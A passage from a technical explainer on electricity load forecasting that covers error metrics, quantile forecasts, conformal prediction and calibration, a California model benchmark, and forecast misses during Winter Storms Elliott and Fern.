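| MAPE | 2% | 2% |
| Root mean squared error | 400 MW | 959 MW |
| Bias | +400 MW | −208 MW |
| Under-forecast rate | 0% | 52% |
| Largest under-forecast | none | 4,200 MW |

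Subtracting 400 MW from every forecast would make Model A perfect. Model B is closer than Model A in 95 hours out of 100, but in the other five it leaves the operator 4,200 MW short, and no constant correction would fix it.

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight than MAPE does. Models can rank differently on the two measures. In the six-grid benchmark by Hong and colleagues, PowerMamba had the third-lowest MAPE of five models in New York at 24 hours, 4.56%, but the highest RMSE, 8.19% of average load. iTransformer had the highest MAPE but the third-lowest RMSE.

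Because MAPE divides by the actual load, it gives less weight to misses at peak, when spare capacity is scarcest. A 1,000 MW miss counts as 5% on a 20,000 MW night but only 2.5% at a 40,000 MW peak. Dividing by the actual load also makes MAPE favor low forecasts. If load is equally likely to be 16,000 or 24,000 MW, a forecast of 20,000 MW has an expected MAPE of 20.8%, while a forecast of 16,000 MW has one of 16.7%. A developer who picks models by MAPE alone therefore slightly favors models that forecast too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

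### Bias, under-forecasts, peaks and tails

**Bias** is the average of forecast minus actual load, so a positive bias means the model over-forecasts on average. The **under-forecast rate** is the share of hours in which load exceeded the forecast. An operator needs both, because a model that forecasts 100 MW too low in nine hours and 900 MW too high in the tenth has zero bias but an under-forecast rate of 90%.

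**Peak-hour error** is the forecast error in the hour when the day's load was highest. Some reports instead compare the day's highest forecast with its highest load, which ignores timing. Suppose load peaks at 30,000 MW at 5 p.m., while the forecast is 28,800 MW for 5 p.m. and peaks at 29,900 MW at 6 p.m. The two peaks differ by only 100 MW, but the forecast for 5 p.m. is 1,200 MW too low.

Even an unbiased model will appear to forecast too low in the hours of highest actual load, because load in those hours is often higher than expected. To test for bias on high-load days, the tester should group the hours by something known beforehand, such as forecast load or forecast temperature.

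**Tail error** measures rare large misses. One common version reports the under-forecast that only 0.5% of hours exceeded, or about 44 hours in a year. In Hong and colleagues' benchmark, S-Mamba's 24-hour forecasts for MISO had a MAPE of 2.33%, but in the worst 0.5% of hours they were at least 8.7% too low. For New England, the MAPE was 5.95%, and forecasts in the worst 0.5% of hours were at least 17.5% too low. Tail figures are less certain than averages, since 44 hours may come from a handful of hot days.

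### Deriving a target quantile from unequal costs

An under-forecast usually costs more per megawatt than an over-forecast, so the cheapest forecast to act on is higher than the middle of the likely loads. How much higher depends on the two costs. Let C_under be the cost of each MW by which load exceeds the forecast, and C_over the cost of each MW by which the forecast exceeds load. The expected cost of acting on a forecast x is:

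cost(x) = C_under × E[max(load − x, 0)] + C_over × E[max(x − load, 0)]

E stands for the average over all the loads that might occur. Now raise x by 1 MW. If load turns out to be above x, the change saves C_under. Otherwise it adds C_over. Let q be the probability that load is at or below x. The extra MW then saves (1 − q) × C_under on average and costs q × C_over. Raising the forecast pays until the two amounts are equal, which happens at:

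q = C_under ÷ (C_under + C_over)

If forecasting too low costs $900 per MW and forecasting too high costs $100 per MW, q is 900 ÷ 1,000 = 0.9. The best forecast is then the 90% quantile, the value that load should stay below nine times out of ten. At the 80% quantile, raising the forecast by one MW would save an expected 0.2 × 900 = $180 and cost an expected 0.8 × 100 = $80. At the 90% quantile, the expected saving and cost are both $90. If the two costs per MW are equal, q is 0.5 and the best forecast is the median.

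The costs are much harder to obtain than the formula. In *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, Hong and Lee (2026) tried to estimate the ratio of the costs from California's 2025 market prices. They took the average amount by which the real-time price rose above the day-ahead price and divided it by the average amount by which it fell below. The ratio was between 0.71 and 0.78 across the areas they studied, which gives a target quantile of 0.41 to 0.44. Taken literally, this means operators should forecast slightly below the median.

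Hong and Lee reject that reading because average price differences do not fully reflect the cost of a shortage. They multiply the ratio by a "reliability premium" that the operator chooses, and never let the target fall below 0.5. With a ratio of 0.78, a target of 0.9 requires a premium of about 11.5. The choice of quantile is therefore mostly a policy decision, and an operator should record it as one.

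The derivation also assumes that every MW of shortage costs the same, but operators can cover the first few hundred MW from reserves at modest cost and may have to disconnect customers to cover the last few. A 90% quantile limits how often load exceeds the forecast but not by how much.

### Pinball loss

Pinball loss scores a quantile forecast. For a forecast of the q quantile, it is:

- q × (actual − forecast) if load exceeded the forecast
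- (1 − q) × (forecast − actual) if it did not

At q = 0.9, pinball loss is 900 for a forecast that is 1,000 MW too low and 100 for one that is 1,000 MW too high. Lower is better. This is the cost function above with C_under set to q and C_over to 1 − q, so the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the q quantile. Developers can therefore use pinball loss to train and test quantile models. At q = 0.5, it is half the absolute error.

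Two other common scores build on the pinball loss. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles, so it measures the accuracy of the whole distribution. For a single-value forecast, it equals the absolute error, so testers can compare single-value and probabilistic forecasts in MW. The Winkler score is for forecasts that give a range. For a 90% range, it is the width plus 20 times the distance by which load fell outside, so a model cannot improve its score just by making its ranges very wide or very narrow.

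### How models produce a range

**Quantile regression** trains a model with pinball loss instead of squared error. A 90% range needs two quantiles, 5% and 95%, which can come from two models or from one model with two outputs. The range can widen on days that are hard to predict, if the inputs indicate which days those are. But quantile regression does not guarantee that the range will contain the intended share of loads. Separately trained quantiles can also cross, so that the 95% quantile is below the 90% quantile. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (2026) describes both problems.

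**Ensembles** estimate uncertainty from the spread among many forecasts. Weather centers run their models dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions. Running a load model on each of 50 such weather forecasts gives 50 possible loads, and the middle 90% of them form a range. This range widens when the weather is uncertain, such as when a storm front may arrive at 3 p.m. or at 8 p.m. But it is often too narrow because all 50 loads come from the same load model and contain its errors. Using several different load models helps reduce this problem.

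**Conformal prediction** sets the width of a prediction interval from the model's past errors. It works with any forecast, including one that a vendor supplies as a single number with no interval.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs past forecasts for hours the model did not train on. Suppose there are 199 of these forecasts and the target coverage is 90%.

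1. Calculate the absolute error of each of the 199 forecasts, in MW.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply the number of errors plus one by the target, and round up: 200 × 0.9 = 180.
4. Take the 180th smallest error. Say it is 1,150 MW.
5. Add it to and subtract it from each new forecast. A forecast of 21,000 MW becomes a range from 19,850 to 22,150 MW.

If the new error is of the same kind as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 180 in 200 chance of being no larger than the 180th smallest old error. This guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the range is wider.

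Adding one in step 3 matters when there are few errors. With ten errors and a 90% target, the formula gives 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the range must use the largest error. *pyconformal* (2026), which introduces a software package for conformal prediction, found that a rival package interpolated between errors and used a value just above the second largest. Its 90% ranges then covered only about 80% of outcomes. High targets need many errors for the same reason. A 99.5% target needs at least the 199 errors in the example, and with that many, the largest error sets the range.

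An operator who cares only about shortages can use signed errors (actual minus forecast) and add the 180th smallest to the forecast. This gives an upper limit that load should exceed 10% of the time.

The basic method gives every hour a range of the same width, whether on a mild night or a hot afternoon. Conformalized quantile regression instead starts from a quantile model's range, whose width can vary by hour. Each past hour's score is the distance from the load to the nearest edge of that hour's range, positive if the load fell outside and negative if it fell inside. For a range of 19,000 to 21,000 MW, a load of 21,300 MW scores +300 and a load of 20,800 MW scores −200. The method then moves both edges outward by the 180th smallest score, or inward if that score is negative.

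### Checking coverage and width

Coverage is the share of actual loads that fall inside the forecast range. A 90% range should cover about 90% of loads, but a model can easily reach that target with ranges too wide to use. In a comparison on New South Wales electricity demand in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026), one method covered 93.9% of loads, but its average width was infinite because some of its ranges had no limit. Testers should therefore report width alongside coverage and, among models that reach the target, prefer those with narrower ranges.

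Overall coverage can also hide the hours in which a range fails. A range that covers 95% of loads on 90 mild days and 45% on 10 hot days covers 90% overall. Split conformal prediction does not prevent this, because it guarantees coverage only on average over all conditions. A test should therefore report coverage by hour of day and by forecast temperature, and count misses above and below the range separately.

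Grouping forecast errors by temperature is worthwhile even where temperature has a small average effect. In Hong and Lee's California forecasts, the average miss grew by 24 MW per degree Celsius, a weak relationship, but the largest 10% of errors occurred more often at both temperature extremes. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) treats it as well known that the calibration of load forecasts deteriorates badly in extreme weather.

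Correcting forecast ranges on average does not correct them for each hour. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) examined ranges for renewable output in the Southwest Power Pool. Conformalized quantile regression widened the range for every hour by the same small amount, even at midday, when the ranges were already wide. A version that gave more weight to past errors from similar conditions narrowed many of the midday ranges and widened those in the early morning and evening.

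Error estimates for small groups of hours need caution, because a few dozen hot hours may come from only three or four days. A 90% range for each hour does not ensure that all 24 loads fall within their ranges on 90% of days. If misses were independent, that would happen on only 8% of days. Errors in neighboring hours tend to go the same way, so the true share is higher, but measuring it requires testing whole days.

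### Why the guarantee fails when conditions change

The counting argument requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the errors would not change their joint probabilities. Load errors often violate this condition. Errors from April are a poor guide to those in July, and a new data center or rapid growth in rooftop solar can make new errors larger than the old ones suggest. Errors in consecutive hours also tend to be similar. If the 199 errors are from consecutive hours, they cover little more than eight days and perhaps a single spell of weather.

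The simplest remedy is to keep recalculating the width from recent errors. **Adaptive conformal inference**, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, goes a step further and also adjusts the target. It keeps a working miss rate, which starts at the desired 10%, and updates it after each outcome:

new rate = old rate + γ × (10% − miss)

Here "miss" is 100% if load fell outside the range and 0% if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points and each hit raises it by 0.05. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which pulls the long-run miss rate toward 10%. After 11 misses in a row, the working rate is about 5%, and the method uses the 190th smallest error instead of the 180th.

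This method's guarantee does not require exchangeability, but it applies to the long-run average. Sanchela and Anand (2026) give the bound in *Local Matters*. If the working rate starts at 10%, the average miss rate after t outcomes differs from the target by at most (0.9 + γ) ÷ (γ × t). With γ = 0.005, that is 2.1 percentage points after a year of hourly outcomes. After a week, the bound is above 100 points and therefore uninformative. A larger γ makes the range adapt faster but also makes its width swing more. If the working rate falls to zero or below, the formula gives an infinitely wide range, so a control room needs to cap the width.

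Sanchela and Anand used nine series of wind, solar and hydro output to measure how often prediction ranges reached their 90% coverage target within a 24-hour window. Adaptive conformal inference reached it in about 61% of windows, which they consider a serious weakness. But the test is strict, because reaching 90% in 24 hours allows at most two misses. Even a range that covers 90% of outcomes on average, with independent misses, would pass in only 56% of windows.

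Their measure of severity is better evidence that misses clustered. The average shortfall in a window's coverage was 3 to 6 percentage points, against about 2.5 for a perfect range. Their modified method reached the target in more windows, but its ranges were usually more than 10% wider and covered about 93% overall.

### What recalibration achieved on load data

In the longest test, Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, put split conformal ranges around the day-ahead load forecast that New York's grid operator publishes. They treated each hour of the day as its own series, corrected the forecast for its typical error over two years, and set the width of the ranges from errors in the following two years. They used errors only up to two days before the target day, because the previous day was not yet over when the forecast came out.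 They fixed the design using data up to 2013, then ran it once on 111,010 hours from January 2014 to August 2026.

The 90% ranges covered 89.5% of loads, with an average width of 1,017 MW, or 5.8% of the forecast. Coverage in single years varied from 83.3% in 2016 to 93.4% in 2019, so in 2016 load fell outside the range 16.7% of the time instead of the intended 10%. Using quantile regression to vary the width with the season and the forecast level gave the same overall coverage and slightly wider ranges. An operator can get a usable range around an existing forecast with little more than a sorted list of errors, but the stated coverage may not hold in a given year.

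Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift*, studied day-ahead errors in net load on the Texas grid (ERCOT). They trained quantile models on data from 2022 and 2023, refitted them every month, and tested them on 2024 and 2025. The models' 90% ranges covered only 85.8% of outcomes. Net load was above the range in 9.3% of hours and below it in 5.0%, so most misses were in the direction that can cause shortages.

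Adaptive conformal inference raised coverage to just over 90%, but load was still above the range in about 6.4% of hours and below it in 3.3%. Updating the two edges separately brought both rates close to 5%. Miss rates at each edge still varied from 2.5% to 8.7% across the hours of the day, and using a separate update for each of those hours narrowed the spread to between 3.7% and 5.6%.

Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues updated the working rate once a day with a step size of 0.005. With a starting rate of 10% and two years of daily updates, their formula guarantees only that the miss rate will be within about 25 percentage points of the target. The formula does not guarantee the close match seen in Texas over two years, so an operator elsewhere would have to test for it again.

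A simpler method, which recalculates the conformal correction from the latest 100 days without adjusting the target, did almost as well on overall coverage in Texas, also reaching slightly more than 90%. The *pyconformal* tests on hourly demand in the Australian state of Victoria gave a similar result. A forecasting package's default 90% ranges covered 64.7% of loads, while plain split conformal prediction, recalibrated before every forecast, reached the stated 90% with wider ranges and no adaptive step.

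Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, tested a more abrupt change. They forecast the power draw of a research cluster with 448 graphics processors that drew only 31 kW on average. In mid-May 2021, the typical number of processors in use rose from about 250 to 350. They had trained a tree ensemble mostly on data from the quieter period. In August and September, its 90% ranges for the next 24 hours contained 63.4% of the actual values. Recalibrating the ranges on errors from the previous 14 days, using errors from similar levels of activity where possible, raised coverage to 87.3%.

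A neural network that took the last 24 hours as input had 87.6% coverage without recalibration, because its inputs already reflected the higher electricity use. Recalibrating this model hardly changed the coverage but widened the average range from 10.9 to 12.6 kW. Recalibration is still a useful safeguard, but it matters less for a model whose inputs reflect the change in use.

### Hong and Lee's test in California

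Hong and Lee examine whether the model with the lowest average error is also the safest one to operate with. Both work at Gramm AI, a forecasting company, and also led the six-grid benchmark. They use 84,498 hourly load records from California, covering the whole system and four utility areas from November 2023 to November 2025.

The comparison covered the five architectures from the benchmark, Mamba-ProbTSF (a version of S-Mamba that predicts a mean and a variance), and the pretrained model Chronos. Each model received ten days of load data. Some versions also received eight weather variables from weather stations, shifted in time because buildings warm up slowly. Temperature correlated most strongly with the load three hours later.

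The main comparison was a rolling-origin test. Training started with 180 days and repeated every 90 days on all the data up to that point, and each model issued one 48-hour forecast a day. This produced 477 forecasts for the whole system. At 24 hours ahead, the MAPE with and without weather was:

| Model | Load only | With weather |
|---|---|---|
| PowerMamba | 7.31% | 3.68% |
| iTransformer | 6.85% | 4.15% |
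| S-Mamba | 8.03% | 4.47% |
| Mamba-ProbTSF | 7.89% | 4.52% |
| PatchTST | 4.89% | 4.72% |

Weather data appears to halve PowerMamba's error. But some of the load-only figures are doubtful because the paper gives different values for the same model. Mamba-ProbTSF's load-only error for the whole system is 7.89% in one table and 4.29% in another. Compared with the lower figure, adding weather data made that model slightly less accurate. Several models also had larger errors one hour ahead than 12 hours ahead, probably because each lead time always fell on the same hour of the day, as in the first *Bellwether* analysis.

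Hong and Lee compare PowerMamba's 3.68% MAPE with the 4.55% that California's operator recorded in a July 2024 heat wave, but the operator's figure covers nine very hot days, while PowerMamba's covers a much longer period of mixed weather. Their models also used measured weather rather than forecasts. Adding random temperature errors with a standard deviation of 3°C raised PowerMamba's MAPE only to 3.72%, whereas in Kaljevic and colleagues' tests, adding errors removed most of the benefit of using temperature at one utility. However, Hong and Lee changed only the temperature, so much of the same information was still available to the model from the exact dew point and sunshine data.

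### Reserve for the worst under-forecasts

Hong and Lee measured tail risk as the capacity an operator would have to add to the forecast to cover demand in 99.5% of all hours. This includes hours when the forecast was too high, because their formula counts each over-forecast as an error of zero. They express the capacity as a percentage of the forecast, so a requirement of 13% at a forecast of 30,000 MW is 3,900 MW.

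They reported this figure for a second experiment, which compared ways of training the models. It used a single split of the data into training and test periods instead of the rolling test, so its results are not comparable with those above. All the models had weather inputs, and Hong and Lee trained each in three ways:

- **Squared error**, the usual method, which treats misses in both directions alike.
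- **Quantiles**, which uses pinball loss for the 2.5%, 50% and 97.5% quantiles and gives each outer quantile four times the weight of the median.
- **Quantiles with limits**, which adds penalties for habitual over-forecasting.

The forecast in each case is the model's central one, 24 hours ahead.

| Model | Training | MAPE | Reserve for 99.5% | Bias (MW) | Under-forecast rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
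| S-Mamba | Squared error | 4.42% | 16.28% | +244 | 43.5% |
| | Quantiles | 3.63% | 13.65% | +405 | 34.0% |
| | With limits | 3.86% | 12.75% | +508 | 31.2% |
| PowerMamba | Squared error | 3.95% | 12.91% | +371 | 38.4% |
| | Quantiles | 4.19% | 13.65% | +480 | 34.6% |
| | With limits | 9.01% | 7.42% | +2,027 | 6.2% |
| Mamba-ProbTSF | Squared error | 4.26% | 14.86% | +177 | 44.9% |
| | Quantiles | 3.69% | 14.17% | +355 | 36.2% |
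| | With limits | 3.84% | 17.45% | −326 | 64.3% |
| iTransformer | Squared error | 9.34% | 28.70% | +109 | 50.6% |
| | Quantiles | 10.08% | 13.83% | +1,862 | 21.2% |
| | With limits | 5.04% | 15.18% | +456 | 38.4% |

S-Mamba with quantile training has the lowest MAPE in the table, 3.63%, but not the lowest tail risk. It needs a reserve of 13.65%, while PowerMamba with squared-error training has a MAPE of 3.95% and needs a reserve of 12.91%. The difference in reserve is small and may not hold in a different test period.

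### "Fake safety" and the limits on bias

Quantile training halved iTransformer's reserve requirement, but it reduced under-forecasts partly by raising the model's forecasts in general. Hong and Lee call this apparent improvement "fake safety". The average bias rose from +109 to +1,862 MW, and forecasts were too high in 79% of hours instead of 49%.

Suppose a forecast needs 3,000 MW of reserve. Adding 1,000 MW to every forecast cuts the measured requirement to 2,000 MW, but the operator still needs the same total capacity. The other 1,000 MW has moved from the reserve into the schedule, where generators burn fuel to meet load that usually does not appear. Quoting the reserve as a percentage of the forecast makes the inflated model look even better, because the forecast in the denominator has grown.

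Inflation accounts for only part of iTransformer's gain. At a forecast of 30,000 MW, its requirement fell by about 4,460 MW, while its bias shifted upward by 1,753 MW, roughly two-fifths of that. Quantile training raised the other three models' bias by only 109 to 179 MW. iTransformer's larger shift may be related to the weights, since the median, which serves as the schedule, received only one-ninth of the total.

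Hong and Lee propose limits that work as penalties during training. The first applies when the median forecast's average bias 24 hours ahead exceeds a budget, which they set to zero. The second applies when the share of over-forecast hours exceeds a chosen ceiling. Neither penalty discourages forecasts that are too low.

The limits worked in iTransformer, where bias fell from +1,862 to +456 MW and MAPE halved, while the reserve requirement rose only from 13.83% to 15.18%. They did not work in the other models. Bias rose in S-Mamba, and in PowerMamba it rose to +2,027 MW with a MAPE of 9%. Mamba-ProbTSF switched to consistent under-forecasting. None of the three models with a positive bias came close to the budget of zero. A penalty acts on the training data and is traded off against the rest of the loss, so it cannot ensure that the bias stays within budget on new data.

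It is safer to measure bias directly on recent forecasts, keep the schedule at the median, and carry the upper quantile as a separate figure. The operator can then see how much of the planned capacity is expected load and how much is protection against error. Hong and Lee's training method was unreliable, but their reporting rule supports this approach. Under that rule, nobody should accept a lower reserve figure without seeing the bias and over-forecast rate beside it.

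The numbers deserve less weight than the rule. The study covers one grid over two years with few extreme days, and it compares losses on only one test period. In a test of 2,500 hours, for example, the worst 0.5% would be about 13 hours, which could all fall in a single hot week. The researchers also work for a company with an interest in how operators judge forecasts. Anyone planning to use these training methods should repeat the comparison on their own grid, with archived weather forecasts and several test periods.

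## Testing for extreme weather and other rare conditions

Even several test periods may not include a severe storm, and if they do, an average error hides its effect. In January 2026, PJM's day-ahead forecasts missed the daily peak by an average of 1.87% (Smith and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*), but the forecast for January 27 was 7.65% too high. If the monthly figure is a simple average of the daily errors, the four worst days account for more than a third of the total error, and the error on the other 27 days averaged about 1.4%.

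Rare days are also harder to forecast than ordinary ones, partly because the training data contain few of them. If a certain kind of storm comes once in ten years, three years of data have only a 27% chance of including one. Temperatures may go beyond anything on record, so the model has to extrapolate. Customers also behave differently because schools close and people stay at home.

### What each kind of model does beyond its data

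Suppose a grid's load at 7 a.m. on a winter weekday is 20,000 MW at 50°F and rises by 200 MW for each degree colder. Below 20°F, heat pumps draw too little heat from the air and switch on electric heating elements, so load rises by 350 MW per degree. It reaches 29,500 MW at 10°F, the coldest temperature in the training data. Tomorrow will be 0°F, and load will be 33,000 MW.

| Model | Forecast at 0°F | Error |
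|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | 28,800 MW | −4,200 MW |
| Regression with one heating slope | 30,900 MW | −2,100 MW |
| Neural network, final slope of 250 MW per degree | 32,000 MW | −1,000 MW |
| Neural network, final slope of 450 MW per degree | 34,000 MW | +1,000 MW |
| Regression with an added slope below 20°F | 33,000 MW | 0 MW |

The tree ensemble groups the 0°F morning with the coldest mornings in the training data, here those between 10 and 14°F, and forecasts that group's average load. It would forecast the same load at −10°F. Having the trees forecast the change from a baseline helps only if that change is within the range of past changes. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, the temperature in PJM's area fell by a record 29°F in 12 hours. PJM gives the previous record as 22°F.

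The regression with one slope extends its straight line to colder temperatures. If the training mornings are spread evenly between 10 and 50°F, the best-fitting line rises by only 223 MW for each degree the temperature drops, because most of those mornings are too warm for the heating elements to matter.

Many neural networks use a nonlinear function called ReLU, which makes the fitted curve a series of straight pieces. Beyond the data, the last piece continues at the same slope. That slope depends on a few very cold mornings, so two networks that agree closely between 10 and 50°F can differ by 2,000 MW at 0°F. Networks built on functions that level off, such as the sigmoid, eventually produce flat forecasts, as tree-based models do. A developer can check for disagreement with little computing by training the same network ten times from different random starting points and comparing the forecasts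 at temperatures colder than any in the data.

The last model is exact only because the modeler knew about heat pumps and chose the right slope. A slope of 600 MW per degree would have put the forecast 5,000 MW too high. A physical term also needs a ceiling, because load levels off once every heater or air conditioner is running constantly.

### Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the central and eastern United States in December 2022. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) examined the peak load forecasts that eight balancing authorities made for December 23 and 24, one to four days ahead. Only eight of the 64 forecasts were too high. The average error was 11.25% for December 23 and 8.51% for December 24, although many of these operators normally aim for 3% or less. The forecasts generally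 improved as the storm approached, but one operator's day-ahead forecast for December 23 was still 11.6% too low, according to Power Magazine.

S&P Global (2023) collected figures from individual grid operators. In the table, the error is a share of the actual load.

| Operator | Day | Forecast peak | Actual peak | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (ERCOT) | December 22 | 67,775 MW | 73,658 MW | −8.0% |
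| MISO | December 23 | 100,033 MW | 105,916 MW | −5.6% |
| PJM | December 23 | about 127,000 MW | about 140,500 MW | −9.6% |

PJM reported an 8% error for December 23, which does not match the rounded megawatt figures. The gap is exactly 5,883 MW for both Texas and MISO, which may be a copying error in the article, although the percentages match those the operators gave. ERCOT was using a backup forecasting system at the time. The Southwest Power Pool reported a 9% error. ISO New England forecast its peak accurately but was less accurate in off-peak hours.

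Wrong temperature forecasts caused only part of the error. Several operators reran their models with the actual temperatures, a test called a backcast, and the results were still off. Most operators' models used only three years of load data. One operator's temperatures were three standard deviations below its normal December lows. MISO told S&P Global that no December day in its records was nearly as cold as December 23 was expected to be. A model that pools December with January and February has more cold days to learn from.

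The storm's timing made matters worse because operators expected load to fall over the holiday weekend, as it usually does, but the extreme cold outweighed that effect. The temperature fell so quickly that heating systems ran constantly instead of switching on and off, and load stayed unusually high overnight. Strong wind pushed cold air into buildings. FERC and NERC also emphasize electric heating. At −10°F, a home with a heat pump can draw up to four times as much power as at 32°F.

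The two operators with the lowest errors on December 24, the Kentucky utility LG&E/KU and South Carolina's Santee Cooper, had added a margin to their forecasts. This is weak evidence for adding a margin in general, because nearly every forecast was too low in that storm and almost any upward adjustment would have helped. The inquiry also found that operators whose staff took part in the forecasting did somewhat better than those that treated a vendor's forecast as a "black box".

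Six balancing authorities disconnected customers, shedding a total of more than 5,400 MW at different times. It was the largest controlled load shedding in the history of the Eastern Interconnection, the grid covering most of the eastern half of the country. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which had never before ordered such cuts, shed about 1,500 MW for two hours on December 23 and, by its own estimate, up to 3,200 MW the next morning.

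The shortage came mainly from generator outages, not low load forecasts. At the worst moment, 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly out of service across the Eastern Interconnection. In PJM, forced outages reached about 46,000 MW, more than three times the error in its load forecast. FERC and NERC conclude that accurate load forecasts alone could not have made up for those losses. But the low forecasts helped convince operators that they had enough reserves, and by the time they realized they did not, they had few options left.

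### PJM's over-forecast in January 2026

In November 2025, PJM's load forecast error at the daily peak was only 1.17% (RTO Insider, *PJM Operating Committee Briefs*, 2025). Two months later, Winter Storm Fern brought snow and ice, followed by a week of deep cold. Load averaged 125,573 MW over ten days, the highest ten-day average in PJM's history, according to *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), an analysis by PJM's independent market monitor.

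PJM nevertheless forecast far too much load. The table uses figures from PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026). The forecast is the one in force at 6 p.m. the day before, and the bids are the amounts buyers offered to buy in the day-ahead market.

| Day | Forecast peak | Bids for that hour | Actual peak | Forecast error | Bid error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | 147,242 MW | 137,183 MW | 136,400 MW | +7.9% | +0.6% |
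| January 28 | 144,440 MW | 133,187 MW | 136,600 MW | +5.7% | −2.5% |
| January 29 | 141,425 MW | 135,913 MW | 139,000 MW | +1.7% | −2.2% |
| January 30 | 141,706 MW | 132,636 MW | 138,500 MW | +2.3% | −4.2% |

Smith and Kimmel give slightly different values for the first two errors, 7.65% and 5.41%, probably because the actual loads in PJM's slides are preliminary. On January 27, market bids were much closer to the actual load than the forecast was, partly by luck. Buyers bid well below PJM's forecast on every day of the storm, so their bids were accurate when the forecast was too high but too low when the forecast was nearly right.

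PJM's main explanation is temperature. The wind-adjusted temperature on January 27 was 6°F warmer than PJM had expected on January 22, and weather forecasts remained too cold all week, even a day ahead. PJM also cites school closures. Schools announce these between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., after PJM's 1 p.m. deadline for publishing its day-ahead forecast and shortly before the morning peak. The announcements have no common format, and nobody has a reliable way to convert them into megawatts.

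PJM's own reasoning allows a rough split of the 10,800 MW miss between temperature error and other causes. Before the storm, PJM started from its record winter peak of 144,000 MW in January 2025, then added about 2,000 MW for load growth and about 2,000 MW because the forecast was 2°F colder. That implies about 1,000 MW per degree. An error of 6°F would then explain about 6,000 MW of the miss, leaving nearly 5,000 MW for closures and model flaws. The split assumes that the temperature forecast was still about 6°F too cold on the evening of January 26. That is plausible, since the load forecast for the peak had hardly changed in four days.

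The over-forecast raised costs by an uncertain amount. Romero Luna puts uplift payments to generators at $805 million over the ten days, and PJM's preliminary figures put $203 million of that on January 27. Much of this came from how gas is sold rather than from the forecast. Gas suppliers sell fuel for the weekend as one package, so PJM had to commit gas plants by 9 a.m. on Friday, January 23, for a period that ended on Tuesday morning. That far ahead, it would have wanted spare capacity whatever the load forecast. Romero Luna also credits PJM's conservative approach since Elliott with cutting fuel-related outages from about 9,500 MW at the peak of that storm to about 1,600 MW at the peak of Fern.

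The weather forecast had missed in the other direction six weeks earlier, when temperatures during a cold spell in mid-December 2025 came in lower than forecast. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) also lists the difficulty of modeling the first cold event of the season. A model that adds a permanent margin for cold weather would have done better in December and worse in January.

### The pandemic and summer heat

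In spring 2020, pandemic lockdowns closed offices, schools and many factories within days. Demand fell on many grids, and the morning rise came later because fewer people were getting up to commute. Temperatures and dates were within the normal range, so a check for unusual weather would not have detected the change. A model that relied on the calendar and temperature would have kept forecasting normal weekday demand. One that also used recent load would have partly corrected itself after a few days.

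Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude later won a competition on forecasting load in such unstable periods, using models that kept adjusting their coefficients as new data arrived. This kind of correction works for a change that lasts for weeks but does little for a snow day, which is over before the model has adjusted.

Heat waves need separate tests because load responds to heat differently. Buildings store heat, so load is usually higher on the fourth hot day than on the first at the same temperature, and a model that uses only the current temperature will forecast too low. Load then levels off as air conditioners reach their limit. The June 2025 heat wave is a good test case for PJM, where load averaged 118,961 MW over the ten days from June 22, a record until Fern. Early-season heat, such as Hydro-Québec faced in May 2024, is another case, because the training data contain few hot spring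 days.

### Do learned models do worse on unusual days?

After Elliott, PJM said its model "had never seen the conditions" of December 23, and MISO pointed to the industry's dependence on historical data. Hong and Lee's California forecasts fit this view, since their largest errors were more common at both temperature extremes. Tree ensembles have a clear mechanism for such errors, because their forecasts stay flat outside the range of their training data.

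But a plain regression also learns its slopes from past load, and the Elliott figures compare operators rather than kinds of model. ISO New England, which has used neural networks for more than 20 years, forecast its Elliott peak accurately. Its spokesman said that New England depends less on electric heating and that temperatures there may have been closer to normal. PJM's forecast error also stayed within its 3% threshold in a January 2024 storm, according to PJM (2024). In January 2026, error in the temperature forecast probably caused more than half of the miss, and any model using the same temperature forecast would have predicted too much load.

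Learned models are at a disadvantage mainly when conditions go beyond their training data and nobody has given them a rule for what happens there. Within the range of the data, there is little sign of a disadvantage. A grid operator can guard against this by running a simple regression with a physically reasonable cold-weather slope alongside the main model and having staff investigate any large difference between the two. FERC and NERC also see promise in using AI to analyze customers' smart meter data, which can show how much of an area's load comes from heating or cooling.

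### EPRI's method for extreme events

According to the *Load Forecasting Initiative* of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), modern methods are accurate on average but can struggle in events such as Winter Storm Elliott. EPRI proposes changing the training data rather than the model, using data augmentation to make the data more varied. This technique has worked well in other areas of machine learning, such as image recognition, where developers add rotated and darkened copies of photographs. EPRI uses Elliott as its example but says the method also applies to heat waves and wildfires.

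For load, a simple version might copy the hours of a past cold snap, lower the temperatures by 10°F and raise the load to match. In the earlier example, the modeler would copy the 10°F mornings, add 3,500 MW to the copies and label them 0°F. A tree ensemble trained with those copies would no longer forecast a flat load between 10 and 0°F.

The added load is an assumption, however, and the model will reproduce it. If the true slope is 500 MW per degree instead of 350, the augmented model will be 1,500 MW too low at 0°F, and testing it on the artificial days will not reveal the error. Augmentation imposes an assumed shape on the model, as the second slope does in the regression. The developer can test that shape only against real storms kept out of both the training data and the augmentation.

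### Designing a stress test

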